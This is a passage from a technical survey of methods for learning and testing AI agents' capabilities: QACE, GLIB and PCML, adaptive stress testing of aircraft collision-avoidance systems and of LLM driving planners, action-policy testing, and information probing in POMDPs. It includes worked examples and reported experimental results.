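| Warehouse Robot | Stacks and unstacks boxes, which may break | 8 | 4 |
| Driver Agent | Drives between locations and changes flat tires | 4 | 2 |
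| First Responder Robot | Drives to emergencies and treats victims | 13 | 10 |
| Elevator Control Agent | Operates several elevators in a building | 12 | 10 |

The main text lists only three capabilities for the cafe robot. Each method learned from a single training problem with at most seven objects. The test problems had twice as many objects, to check that the learned models still worked in larger settings. Each method was run 30 times on each agent, with a limit of four hours per run.

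QACE's final models had a variational distance of approximately zero from the true model for all five agents, computed with the exact formula. The cafe robot was the most realistic agent, with a separate system that turned each instruction into arm and wheel movements. But the predicates and their tests came from the robot's own planning system, so the experiment did not test how QACE would do with a vocabulary that a user had written independently.

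### How GLIB explores

For the other four agents, Verma and colleagues compared QACE with GLIB, an exploration method for agents learning how their world works. *GLIB* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure called goal babbling. The agent picks a random goal that it has never seen satisfied and an action to take once it reaches that goal. For example, a cafe robot might choose the goal of having a can at the dishwasher and the action of picking up the can.

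The agent then uses its current model to plan how to reach the goal. The model may be wrong, but a failed plan shows where it needs correcting. If the agent cannot find a plan after several tries, it takes a random action. It also skips goals that, according to its model, are impossible or unaffected by any action.

GLIB favors new goals, even if reaching them would settle nothing about the model. It does not calculate information gain or look for disagreements between models. QACE instead starts from an undecided entry in the model and uses the planner to find a query that will settle it.

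GLIB has two versions. GLIB-G chooses goals about particular objects, such as "the red can is on table 2", and GLIB-L chooses general ones, such as "some can is on some table". In *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (2025), Srivastava and Verma say that GLIB-G tends to generalize too little and GLIB-L too much. In Chitnis and colleagues' own driving experiments, GLIB-L soon ran out of new goals because there were so few predicates, while GLIB-G kept finding unvisited places.

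Chitnis and colleagues prove that GLIB's model eventually becomes correct if the agent can keep returning to every reachable situation and its learning and planning methods meet certain conditions. The proof gives no upper limit on how long this takes. In their experiments, GLIB did better than several earlier exploration methods, in one case with up to 100 times less data.

*Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning* (2025) also tested an "oracle" that could see the true model. The oracle looked up to two steps ahead and chose actions for which the true model and the learned model made different predictions. This resembles a distinguishing query, except that an assessor has no access to the true model and must compare two guesses at it. The paper treats the oracle as an upper bound on how well GLIB could do.

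### QACE compared with GLIB

QACE learned faster than GLIB for three of the four agents, and its models of the complex agents were more accurate. GLIB-G's accuracy eventually stopped improving, and QACE reached the same accuracy with at most 4% as many samples.

The two versions of GLIB failed in different ways. GLIB-G could take many steps, but once it had learned something wrong, it often kept making and following the same plan. GLIB-L spent so long choosing goals for the complex agents that it reached the time limit after only a few samples.

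GLIB did slightly better than QACE on the Warehouse Robot. Verma and colleagues explain that this agent has only two capabilities, one of them deterministic, so GLIB can learn it from a few observations. But their appendix lists four capabilities for the Warehouse Robot: *stack*, *unstack*, *pick* and *place*. The explanation fits the Driver Agent, which has two capabilities and always succeeds when it changes a tire. The two agents are separate tests. The documentation for QACE's code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *qace*, lists the Warehouse Robot as the standard planning problem Exploding Blocks and the Driver Agent as Tireworld. Either the explanation names the wrong agent or GLIB's small advantage has some other cause.

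Small differences in accuracy are hard to interpret because of how the researchers measured it. GLIB can learn several rules for one capability, so the researchers could not use the exact formula for variational distance. Instead, they took 3,500 random transitions from the true model, had each learned model generate an outcome for the same state and capability, and counted how often that outcome differed from the true model's.

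Even a perfect model gets a poor score on this test when outcomes are random. For *pick-item*, a perfect model would match the robot's actual outcome only 54 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), so it would score 0.46. A model that always predicted success would get a better score, 0.30, even though it leaves out two of the three possible outcomes. The large differences on the complex agents are still informative, especially since QACE's models were nearly perfect when measured with the exact formula. But a model with a narrow lead, like GLIB's on the Warehouse Robot, could be the less accurate one.

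QACE also had more control over the simulator than GLIB. GLIB's agent begins each episode in a random state and has to travel to anything it tests, while QACE can take a state in which a capability works, change one predicate and run the capability again. QACE therefore probably needed less data partly because it could choose the starting state, and the experiments do not separate this advantage from the benefit of the planner's policies.

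## Probabilistic planning: tree search for queries with different predicted outcomes

PCML, which Bramblett and colleagues introduced in December 2025, finds an agent's capabilities itself and plans each query using the outcome probabilities it has estimated so far. QACE needs a list of the capabilities before it starts and chooses queries without using probabilities. PCML can also learn alternative conditions, such as that a robot can pick things up if it is charged or plugged in, but it may have to test an agent in many more situations.

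### Discovering capabilities

PCML finds candidate capabilities much as iCaML does, by looking for changes in the user's predicates, but it starts with a random walk through the simulator. For example, if the cafe robot picks up a can during the walk, PCML adds "hold the can" to its list of candidates. It then adds the same change for other objects of the same type, in case the robot can pick those up too.

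Each capability is an instruction to bring about a result, and the agent decides how to achieve it. PCML updates its list of capabilities after every query because the agent may do something new.

PCML usually starts each query from a state in which the previous one ended, favoring states that are rare in its dataset. It is ten times as likely to choose an end state that appears once as one that appears ten times. If the last query led nowhere or ended too far away, PCML returns to the simulator's initial state. It therefore restores only states the agent has already reached, whereas QACE also creates states by changing one predicate at a time.

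### The pessimistic and optimistic models

PCML compares two models of the agent. For each capability, it groups the states in which it has tried the capability by the outcomes that followed. The pessimistic model predicts a group's outcomes only in that group's states. The optimistic model allows them in every state outside the other groups. When a state meets none of a capability's conditions, a model predicts that nothing changes.

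Suppose PCML has told the cafe robot to pick up a can in two of four possible situations:

| Charged | Plugged in | What happened | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Picked up the can | Picks it up | Picks it up |
| No | No | Nothing | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| Yes | Yes | Not tried | Nothing changes | May pick it up |
| No | Yes | Not tried | Nothing changes | May pick it up |

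In the pessimistic model, the robot can pick up the can when charged and not plugged in. In the optimistic model, it can do so when charged or plugged in. The optimistic model would be correct for a robot that can run on mains power, and the pessimistic model would be correct for one whose charging dock locks its arm.

Two other models also fit the data, each predicting that the robot succeeds in only one of the untried situations. Both lie between the pessimistic and optimistic models. PCML can work with just that outer pair, however many models lie between them. It uses version space learning, a long-standing machine-learning approach that represents a large set of hypotheses by its narrowest and broadest members.

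### Why allowing "or" takes more tests

AIA and QACE would need only one more test in this example. Their preconditions cannot contain "or", so the two results leave only "charged" and "charged and not plugged in". A test with a charged, plugged-in robot would show which is right. Both preconditions predict that a robot with a flat battery will fail.

PCML also has to test a plugged-in robot with a flat battery, since being plugged in might be a second way to meet the condition. Because a result in one state never determines the result in another, the two models coincide only after PCML has tried each capability in every reachable state where their predictions could differ. With ten independent facts, there can be 1,024 such states, while changing one fact at a time from a working state takes ten tests.

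*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) studies deterministic actions with effects that occur only under certain conditions, such as a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. It excludes "or" from these conditions to make learning more efficient. Suppose a patient under 40 has the reaction. If the reaction has only one possible condition, that condition cannot include being over 40. If "or" were allowed, older patients might have the reaction for a separate reason, so we could learn nothing about them from this case.

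Large conditions are hard to learn even without "or". Mordoch and colleagues proved that if a learner's model must never make a wrong prediction, the number of records it needs grows exponentially with the size of the conditions. The main factor in their lower bound is (*F*/3*n*)ⁿ, where *F* is the number of facts and *n* is the maximum number of facts in a condition. With 90 facts, this factor is 30 when *n* is 1, 225 when *n* is 2 and 1,000 when *n* is 3. The proof concerns learners that receive records of other agents' plans, so it does not directly limit a method that chooses its own queries.

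### Turning disagreement into a reward

To find a query on which the two models disagree, PCML solves what Bramblett and colleagues call a distinguishing MDP. It has the usual parts of a Markov decision process, but its states describe the models' predictions:

- **State:** a pair of probability distributions over the possible states of the world, one from each model.
- **Starting state:** both distributions give probability 1 to the state in which the query begins.
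- **Action:** one of the agent's capabilities.
- **Transition:** each model updates its own distribution.
- **Reward:** the distance between the two distributions.

If a model's current distribution is ρ and the next capability is *c*, the new probability of a state *s′* is

ρ′(*s′*) = Σ ρ(*s*) × M(*s′* | *s*, *c*)

where the sum runs over all states *s*. The agent may behave randomly, but each action in this MDP has only one result, because the distributions carry every possible outcome forward.

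The exact version of PCML uses total variation as the distance, which limits a query's information gain but does not determine it. This reward varies by degree, unlike the goal in QACE's planning problem, which is either met or not. A query that reveals a disagreement in 80 percent of runs has four times the reward of one that reveals a disagreement in 20 percent.

### A two-step query

Suppose the robot described in the table is charged, unplugged and next to the can. PCML already has data on the robot plugging itself in, with and without a can in its hand, and this worked 80 percent of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the optimistic model gives every pick-up it allows a 100 percent chance of success.

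If the first instruction is to pick up the can, both models predict success, so the distance is zero. If the first instruction is to plug in, both predict an 80 percent chance that the robot ends up plugged in, and the distance is again zero. But if the robot then has to pick up the can, the models disagree:

| State after plugging in and picking up | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|
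| Plugged in, can on the table | 0.8 | 0 |
| Plugged in, can in hand | 0 | 0.8 |
| Not plugged in, can in hand | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, or ½ × (0.8 + 0.8 + 0) = 0.8. The other three two-step sequences of these instructions produce no disagreement. Looking only one step ahead would give no reason to plug the robot in.

PCML sends the query, and the robot carries it out 25 times. In about 20 of those runs, the robot ends up plugged in. If it then picks up the can, PCML adds the new situation to the pessimistic model's condition. If nothing happens, PCML removes that situation from the optimistic model's condition. Either way, the models now agree about a charged, plugged-in robot, so the next query can concern a robot with a flat battery.

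### Searching the tree

PCML considers sequences of up to 20 capabilities. An agent with 20 capabilities has about 10²⁶ sequences of that length, so PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore a small fraction of them. In each of a search's 1,000 iterations, PCML follows a path down the tree of sequences, extends the tree where the path ends, simulates what might come next, and uses the reward to update the values along the path.

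At each point on the path, the search selects the capability with the highest score:

score(*s*, *c*) = Q(*s*, *c*) + κ × √(ln N(*s*) / N(*s*, *c*))

Q is the estimated value of choosing capability *c* in state *s*. N(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited *s*, and N(*s*, *c*) is the number of times it has chosen *c* there. The constant κ, which Bramblett and colleagues set to √2, controls how much the search favors choices it has rarely tried.

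For example, suppose the search has visited a state 100 times. It has chosen one capability 80 times, with an estimated value of 0.6, and another 20 times, with an estimated value of 0.4. The scores are 0.94 and 1.08, so it tries the second capability next. When the search ends, PCML builds the query policy from the capabilities with the highest Q values and ignores the second term.

Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced this rule, called UCT, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. UCT treats each choice in the tree as a choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. They proved that the probability of a wrong first choice approaches zero as the number of simulated episodes goes to infinity.

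An exhaustive classical planner can prove that no distinguishing query exists from a given state, but PCML cannot, because its 1,000-iteration search can miss a good query. When the search finds nothing, PCML sends the agent a random query policy instead.

### PCML-E and PCML-S

Bramblett and colleagues built two versions of the search. One, PCML-E, keeps the exact distributions. It stores each state as a string of bits, one per fact, along with the state's probability. The value of a path is the sum of the total variation distances along it, so a disagreement that appears early and persists counts several times.

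PCML-E saves time by discarding a new branch if it leads to the same set of possible states as an existing one, even when the probabilities differ. In the two-step example, the robot may or may not be plugged in after either one or two attempts, so PCML-E would discard the second attempt, even though it raises the chance of success from 80 to 96 percent.

PCML-S follows one sampled state at a time. If only one of the two models allows the sampled outcome, the reward is 1, and the search does not have to follow that outcome further because an agent that produced it would already have contradicted the other model. If both models allow the outcome, the reward is 0 and the search continues from there.

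Sampling lets PCML-S choose a different capability for each outcome. In the example, its policy can be to plug in when unplugged and pick up the can when plugged in, which reaches the disagreement within three steps in 96 percent of runs. PCML-E chooses one capability for the whole distribution, so its next instruction does not depend on the outcome of the previous one.

PCML-S ignores differences in probability between outcomes that both models allow. If one model predicts success 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, PCML-E gives a reward of 0.6 and PCML-S gives none. This matters little for the pessimistic and optimistic models, because PCML estimates the probabilities in both from the same records, so they differ mainly in where an outcome can occur.

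### Information gain from a sample of models

Another planning method, MAX, does estimate information gain. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) introduced it for agents that explore an unfamiliar environment. MAX trains several neural networks on different subsets of its experience and uses each one to predict an action's outcome. The reward for an action is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these predictions, which equals the expected information gain if the networks are a fair sample of the possible models. A planner then searches for a course of action with a high total reward.

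MAX therefore doesn't need to list the models or the queries, and the need to list them was the main obstacle to using information gain directly. Shyam and colleagues tested it on a chain of 50 states whose far end is hard to reach by chance. With Monte Carlo tree search as its planner, MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes. Two other exploration methods had tried only 40 percent of them after 60 episodes.

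The networks in MAX's sample may all make the same mistake, in which case MAX finds no disagreement and does not investigate. PCML's optimistic model, by contrast, keeps every untried situation as a candidate for investigation. Bramblett and colleagues compared PCML only with random exploration, so their experiments do not show whether it needs fewer queries than a method like MAX.

### What the theorems guarantee

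The first of PCML's five theorems compares the models with the transitions observed so far. The pessimistic model is sound and complete, meaning that it allows exactly those transitions. The main text calls the optimistic model sound, but the appendix proves only that it is complete. It cannot be sound in this sense because it also allows unobserved transitions.

The other theorems describe what happens as the data grow. Because there are finitely many predicates and objects, some finite set of observations would make the two models coincide. Every model that is complete for the data lies between them, so once they coincide, the only model left is the agent's true model. The estimated probabilities also converge to the true ones as the number of samples in every state goes to infinity.

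These results require that the user's predicates can express the agent's behavior and that PCML has observed every possible outcome in the states it has tried. As with QACE, a limited number of runs can miss a rare outcome. Neither model then includes that outcome for that state, so their predictions can match and still be wrong.

The theorems also do not show whether PCML will collect the observations it needs or how many queries that would take. In the experiments, PCML stopped when 20 queries in a row had produced nothing new or when it reached a time limit.

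### How PCML compared with random exploration

Bramblett and colleagues tested PCML on several simulated agents, including three whose decisions came from neural networks:

- **MiniGrid:** GPT-4.1-mini moves through a 7 × 7 grid with lava, two locked doors and a key. The user's vocabulary records only which quarter of the grid the agent and the key are in.
- **SayCan:** Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chooses skills for a simulated robot that moves four blocks and a cup on a table.
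- **Overcooked:** a policy from reinforcement learning prepares dishes in a kitchen.

For the baseline, they drew a random sequence of 30 capabilities, had the agent run it repeatedly, and learned a model from the results in the same way as PCML. They scored the pessimistic model on about a thousand new sequences of 10 to 30 capabilities.

| Test problem | Better version of PCML | Result |
|---|---|---|
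| MiniGrid | PCML-S | Variational distance about 60% lower than random |
| Overcooked | PCML-E | Variational distance 60% lower than random |
| SayCan | PCML-S | Variational distance about 20% lower than random |

On Blocksworld, where the LAO* planner controls the agent, random exploration performed about as well as PCML at first but eventually needed 19 times as many capability executions to reach the same variational distance. Random sequences may soon cover the common situations and then mostly repeat them, which would explain the later gap. In First Responders, some transitions occur only after particular sequences of capabilities, which PCML consistently found and random exploration did not.

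PCML-S usually did better than PCML-E, which Bramblett and colleagues attribute to PCML-S's ability to adapt to outcomes. In Overcooked, different branches of the search tree had few states in common, so sampling saved little computation and PCML-E did better.

The baseline was weak. It ran each random sequence 25 times, and using a new sequence for every run might have explored more. Before computing the distances, the researchers also removed any rule under which a capability never achieved its intended result, and any capability they had never seen succeed. The distances therefore provide little evidence of how well PCML predicts situations in which an agent always fails, which a user may want to know about.

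### What the models revealed about the agents

The learned models describe several failures that the capabilities' names don't suggest. The MiniGrid agent got the blue key, which was in the southwest of the grid, 80 percent of the time when it started in the northwest, but it failed when it started near the key. When told to go to the northwest, it got there only 10 percent of the time, and on the way it picked up a key and opened a door that it did not need.

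Some of this apparent randomness may come from the vocabulary. The agent might succeed from some squares in a quarter of the grid and fail from others, but a model that records only the quarter has to combine these cases into a single probability.

The SayCan robot put the green block on top of the yellow one in about 6 percent of attempts. In 40 percent of attempts it picked up the whole tower, and it also knocked blocks over or unstacked them. One cause was that its object detector often mistook the yellow block for the green one when they were close together.

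Bramblett and colleagues also tried to generalize the models by replacing particular objects and places with variables, as AIA and QACE do, but the resulting models were inaccurate, as measured by variational distance. The MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid but not from others with the same connections, so no general rule about connected places could describe its behavior. PCML's final models therefore refer to particular objects and places, and a user cannot assume they hold in a new environment.

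Researchers can also model language-model agents without planning queries. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) learned probabilistic models of a hacking agent from recordings of 20 attempts on each of 12 vulnerable machines.

### Why erratic agents reduce the advantage

A planned query is useful only if the agent reaches the situation the query is meant to test. Suppose that takes five steps. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, about 15 of 25 runs reach the situation. If each step succeeds 30 percent of the time, only about one run in 400 does, and there is a 94 percent chance that all 25 runs fail.

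Bramblett and colleagues give this kind of explanation for the small improvement on SayCan. They saw a similar pattern in two other problems, where PCML improved faster than random exploration at the start and then leveled off. In Rendered Blocksworld, a small vision-language model, Phi-4-multimodal-instruct, moves blocks based on images, and its randomness made systematic planning nearly impossible. In Probabilistic Elevators, the agent had little control over whether it reached a state where the models disagreed.

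An erratic agent also makes random exploration more effective, because it reaches many different states whatever its instructions are. Once PCML's queries have revealed the possible outcomes, much of the remaining error is in their estimated probabilities. PCML chooses queries to find new transitions, not to improve these estimates.

MAX had a milder form of the same problem. It took longer to explore the chain when Shyam and colleagues added a state with random transitions. Its reward does not attract it to noise, though, because networks that have all learned that an outcome is random make the same prediction.

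The language models in these experiments are far behind those of late 2026. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several models on 360 planning tasks. GPT-4.1, the larger version of the model in the MiniGrid agent, solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than any conventional planner in the comparison. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a set of unfamiliar interactive games when it could keep only its notes, and 99.9 percent when it could also keep its internal reasoning between turns.

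A newer model in the MiniGrid agent would probably not have the same trouble with the blue key. The SayCan robot's errors might persist longer, since a better language model would not by itself correct the object detector. Anthropic has found that language models' success with robots depends heavily on the control method that connects the two. Where a newer agent acts more reliably, it should more often reach the situations that PCML plans for, so the 20 percent improvement on SayCan may understate how much planned queries help with current systems.

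## Planning tests that expose failures or the reasons for a choice

AIA, QACE and PCML plan queries that separate two models, because they are designed to produce a full description of the agent. Some assessors only need to answer a narrower question. An aviation regulator may want to know how a warning system could let two aircraft collide, and an engineer may want to know why a self-driving car is still standing at a green light. A planner can find tests for these questions too if it is given a different goal.

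### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely series of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method for systems such as aircraft software and autonomous cars. The planner chooses only the disturbances, which are random events around the system, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles.

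Likelihood matters because almost any system fails in bad enough circumstances. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the choice of disturbances as an MDP, with this reward:

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At each step before the end | log p(*x* given *s*), the log of the probability of disturbance *x* in state *s* |
| The run ends in a failure | A fixed bonus |
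| The run ends without a failure | −*d*, where *d* measures how far the run was from a failure |

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most probable one has the highest total. Suppose one path to a collision needs three disturbances with probability 0.1 each, and another needs one with probability 0.01 and two with probability 0.5. The logs add up to −6.9 and −6.0, so the search ranks the second path higher, and it is 2.5 times as likely. The bonus has to be large enough that an improbable failure scores higher than a probable safe run. The distance *d* guides the search before it finds a failure.

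Many simulators do not expose their internal state. For these, the search chooses the random number generator's seeds. Each seed fixes the random events of one step, so replaying the same seeds returns the simulator to an earlier situation. The search explores sequences of seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which PCML also uses for sequences of capabilities.

### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the system as a compiled program. A near miss occurred when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' own maneuvers, which followed a statistical model built from radar data.

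| Search | Encounters searched | Encounters with a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| Three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| Near miss with ACAS X but not with the older system, TCAS | 2,700 | 10 |
| Near miss with TCAS but not with ACAS X | 2,700 | 22 |

Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found no near misses in the same computing time. A simple calculation suggests why. If a near miss takes ten events in a row, each with probability 0.1, random runs produce one in every ten billion attempts on average. A search that could detect progress after every event would need about ten attempts per event, or about a hundred in all.

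The search was trying to cause near misses, so the 18 percent in the table is not a failure rate. In about six million simulated encounters without such a search, a later version of ACAS X had a near miss in about one of every 5,700.

In some of the near misses, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so when the pilot told to climb began to do so, that aircraft was already below the other. In others, three aircraft received contradictory coordination messages and all followed the same vertical instruction, which kept them at similar heights as they converged. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

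The last two rows of the table come from a differential version of the method. It runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one for each system, and rewards a failure in the first copy and a safe result in the second. This is close to a distinguishing query, except that the planner compares two real systems instead of two guesses about one system.

All of these searches require a simulator of the world, a probability for each disturbance and a test for failure. The planner has to run the system but doesn't need to know anything about it. Errors in the probabilities affect which failure looks most likely. For example, Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive, so they think some of the sudden maneuvers are even rarer than their model predicts.

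A failure that the search finds is real within the simulator, and anyone can replay it. When the search finds nothing, the result is much harder to interpret. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the search found no near miss, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) states more generally that stress testing gives no guarantees because it may not cover every scenario.

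### Language models that drive

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, applied the method to language models that drive a simulated car on a highway. They froze the traffic at one moment and changed only the prompt that described it. The search could remove the information from a sensor, add noise, shuffle the details, leave out the worked examples, or tell the model to drive cautiously or aggressively. At least one of the four sensors had to remain, which allowed 15 combinations of sensors and 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible prompt settings for each scene.

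The model answered each new prompt setting five times. In one version of the search, a setting scored higher if the five answers differed, which the researchers took as a sign of uncertainty. In another, it scored higher if the chosen actions led to crashes or other poor results. The reward for each change to the prompt was the resulting increase in score. It did not include the probability of the change, so a common sensor fault counted the same as a rare one, and the search no longer looked for the most likely failure.

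Chakraborty and colleagues tested three small open models on 20 scenes each, comparing a search of the whole set of settings with shorter searches that visited about 60. In both the long and short searches for uncertainty, 43 to 47 percent of the visited settings produced at least three different actions. This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that short searches are efficient, because 60 settings picked at random should contain about the same share as the whole set, and a search that was good at finding bad prompts would have found a higher share. The differences between models are clearer. In the full searches, the share was about 60 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and 24 percent for Qwen 3.0 8B.

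The planner needs a description of which observations the model receives and how they can be wrong, and someone has to write the program that turns those observations into prompts. To search for crashes, the planner also needs an estimate of how good each action is. It doesn't need access to the model's internals.

A search can try all 240 settings, which is impossible with the aircraft. But finding no problem would not prove there is none, even for that scene, because an action that the model chooses 10 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of not appearing in five answers.

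### Deciding whether a failure is the policy's fault

In some of the aircraft encounters, one aircraft suddenly climbed or descended toward another just before they passed, leaving ACAS X too little time to prevent the near miss. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer et al., 2022) criticizes earlier failure searches for counting such cases against the system. It defines a bug as a state from which some other policy would do better. If the test is whether the policy reaches its goal, a state is a bug when the policy fails from it but some plan would succeed.

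Action-policy testing has two stages. The first collects test states by taking short random walks from states it already has, favoring actions that lead to states where the policy does badly. The second uses planning to decide which of the collected states are bugs.

Finding the best plan from every test state would usually take too long, since people train policies for problems that are hard to plan for. The researchers therefore use test oracles, which are quicker checks that confirm some bugs and miss others. One oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the policy take over. If the policy now succeeds where it failed before, a better course of action exists and the state is a bug. Another oracle applies when the agent can repair the effects of any action. Every state then has a solution, so every failure is a bug.

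Steinmetz and colleagues also examined whether estimates could replace an actual plan. Suppose the policy takes 12 steps to reach its goal. Finding a 10-step plan shows that the policy did badly, but proving that every plan needs at least 8 steps does not, because the best plan may also take 12. They proved that with upper and lower bounds of this kind, the only way to confirm a bug is to find a solution better than the policy's.

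They tested neural-network policies on ten planning problems, using only versions that the policy could solve from the normal starting state. The table gives averages for six of the problems. For the last column, they used exact checks of whether a state has a solution.

| Planning problem | Test states | States where the policy failed | Failures confirmed as bugs by the two-action check | Failures that were really bugs |
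|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 151 | 100 | 98% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 145 | 116 | 65% | 100% |
| VisitAll | 79 | 76 | 20% | 100% |
| Floortile | 186 | 185 | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 139 | 131 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Spanner | 143 | 140 | 0% | 0% |

In Spanner, the policy failed from 140 of 143 test states because the random walks had led to states from which no policy could reach the goal. It solved the other three. An assessor who only counted failures would have judged this policy one of the worst in the table.

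The planner needs a complete model of the world, including what every action does. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method assumes this model is available and deterministic. The only information the planner needs about the agent is which action the agent chooses in each state.

A policy may still have bugs when the method confirms none, because the random walks may not have reached the bad states or the oracle may have missed them. In VisitAll, the two-action check missed four fifths of the bugs, so the policy may still be at fault for a failure the check cannot confirm.

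### Faster checks and faulty decisions

Some later checks compare a policy's results on two tests instead of searching for a plan. If a policy solves a problem but fails on an easier version, the easier version must have a solution, so the failure is a bug. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, found that these comparisons detect bugs much more quickly than search-based checks.

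Such comparisons may not need a model of the world. *Gimitest* (2026) presents a testing tool that found more than 100 bugs in a policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The tool started the pole closer to upright, which was meant to make each test easier. The bugs are real only if the new version is easier. A pole leaning right but swinging left may be harder to balance if it starts closer to upright, because it will swing past the middle faster than the cart can follow.

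Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, extended the approach to actions with several possible outcomes. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid danger from there whatever the outcomes. The policy being tested is at fault if it accelerates a car toward a wall, but not if an object hits the car and no policy could have ruled this out.

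By this definition, every earlier state on the way to the wall is also a bug if the car could still have avoided crashing, even a corner that it took correctly 27 steps earlier. Jain and colleagues therefore look for the faulty decision, the one that takes the agent from a safe state to one that may be unsafe. They start from a run that ended in danger and work backward, using a planner to check whether each state was safe.

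Their best method found a faulty decision in 86 percent of the dangerous runs, and nearly always only one per run. In the other runs, either the starting state was already unsafe or the search was inconclusive. When the search finishes, it can also show that a policy was not at fault, by proving that no other policy would have guaranteed safety. This proof requires a correct model of the world and applies only to the states the assessor checked.

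### Failure search compared with learning a model

Adaptive stress testing is better suited than QACE to finding accidents that require a series of unlucky events, because its planner controls the random events and can combine several unlikely ones in a single run. In a QACE query, the assessor chooses the instructions but chance determines the outcome, so even 50 samples can easily miss a rare one.

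Failure search also captures details that the user's vocabulary leaves out. A learned model may not distinguish a can near the edge of a table from one in the middle, but a search run directly in the simulator can find that only the can near the edge falls. The assessor needs a test for the failure but does not need predicates for everything else.

A stress test gives a much narrower result than a learned model, however. A stress test of the cafe robot might show one way to end up with a flat battery and a can on the floor, but it would not list what the robot needs to pick up a can or predict what happens after an untested instruction. A learned model does both, and an assessor can use it to calculate the risk of failures that never occurred during the assessment. It also helps people who want to use the robot successfully, whereas a list of failures mainly helps those who have to repair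 or approve it.

Action-policy testing needs a model of what each action does, and AIA can learn one for a deterministic agent, so the two approaches could work together. If the model contained an error, the test might wrongly report a policy failure because the planner found a supposedly better plan that does not work. The assessor could catch this by running that plan in the simulator before accepting the result.

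### Testing whether missing information explains a choice

An agent may wait because waiting helps it reach its goal, or because it needs time to find something out. *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information* (Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) introduced sequential information probing to tell these reasons apart. The method places the agent in a copy of its world where it can see something that is normally uncertain, and compares its behavior there with its behavior in the original.

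The method applies to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent does not see the full state. The agent keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in, and updates it with every observation. The copy, called the mirror world, has the same actions, outcomes and rewards. The only difference is that the agent sees the true value of one or more chosen features, such as the color of a traffic light.

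In the paper's example, a car at an intersection can take a short route across two lanes of traffic or turn onto a longer one. Its sensors need time to detect oncoming cars and become less accurate when it moves. The car waits, then takes the longer route. If it can see both lanes perfectly for one step, it waits less but still takes the longer route, because it would be uncertain again halfway across. It sometimes takes the short route, but only if it can see both lanes perfectly for several steps. A test that gave the car a perfect view for only one step would therefore not show why it takes the longer route.

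Mahmud and colleagues return the agent to its original world in three ways:

- **After a fixed number of steps:** the agent knows how long the information will last and plans accordingly.
- **At a random time:** the agent may lose the information after any step, and knows this.
- **Without replanning:** the agent receives the information for a fixed number of steps but keeps its original policy.

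For the first, they add a countdown to the state of the planning problem. The agent's observations include the chosen features until the countdown reaches zero. An ordinary POMDP planner computes the best policy for this problem.

They measure the effect in two ways. The value of information is the increase in the reward the agent can expect. The influence of information shows how much less likely an observed behavior becomes. For a series of actions *a* and beliefs *b*, it is

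influence = Σ log₂ π(*a* | *b*) − Σ log₂ π′(*a* | *b′*)

where π is the original policy, and π′ and *b′* are the policy and beliefs with the extra information. The formula averages over the states the agent might have been in. If a car waits with probability 0.8 normally and 0.1 when it can see the traffic light, the influence on one decision to wait is log₂(0.8/0.1), or 3 bits. A large positive influence suggests that the car was waiting for information about the light.

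Several features may matter only in combination, so Mahmud and colleagues divide the effect between them with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The method adds the features in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Suppose seeing neither lane is worth 0 points, seeing only lane 1 is worth 1, seeing only lane 2 is worth 2, and seeing both is worth 7. Lane 1 contributes 1 point if added first and 5 if added second, so its Shapley value is 3. Lane 2 contributes 2 points if added first and 6 if added second, so its Shapley value is 4.

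| Order | Contribution of lane 1 | Contribution of lane 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lane 1 first | 1 | 6 |
| Lane 2 first | 5 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 4 |

The two averages add up to the full 7 points. Revealing one lane at a time would account for only 3 of them.

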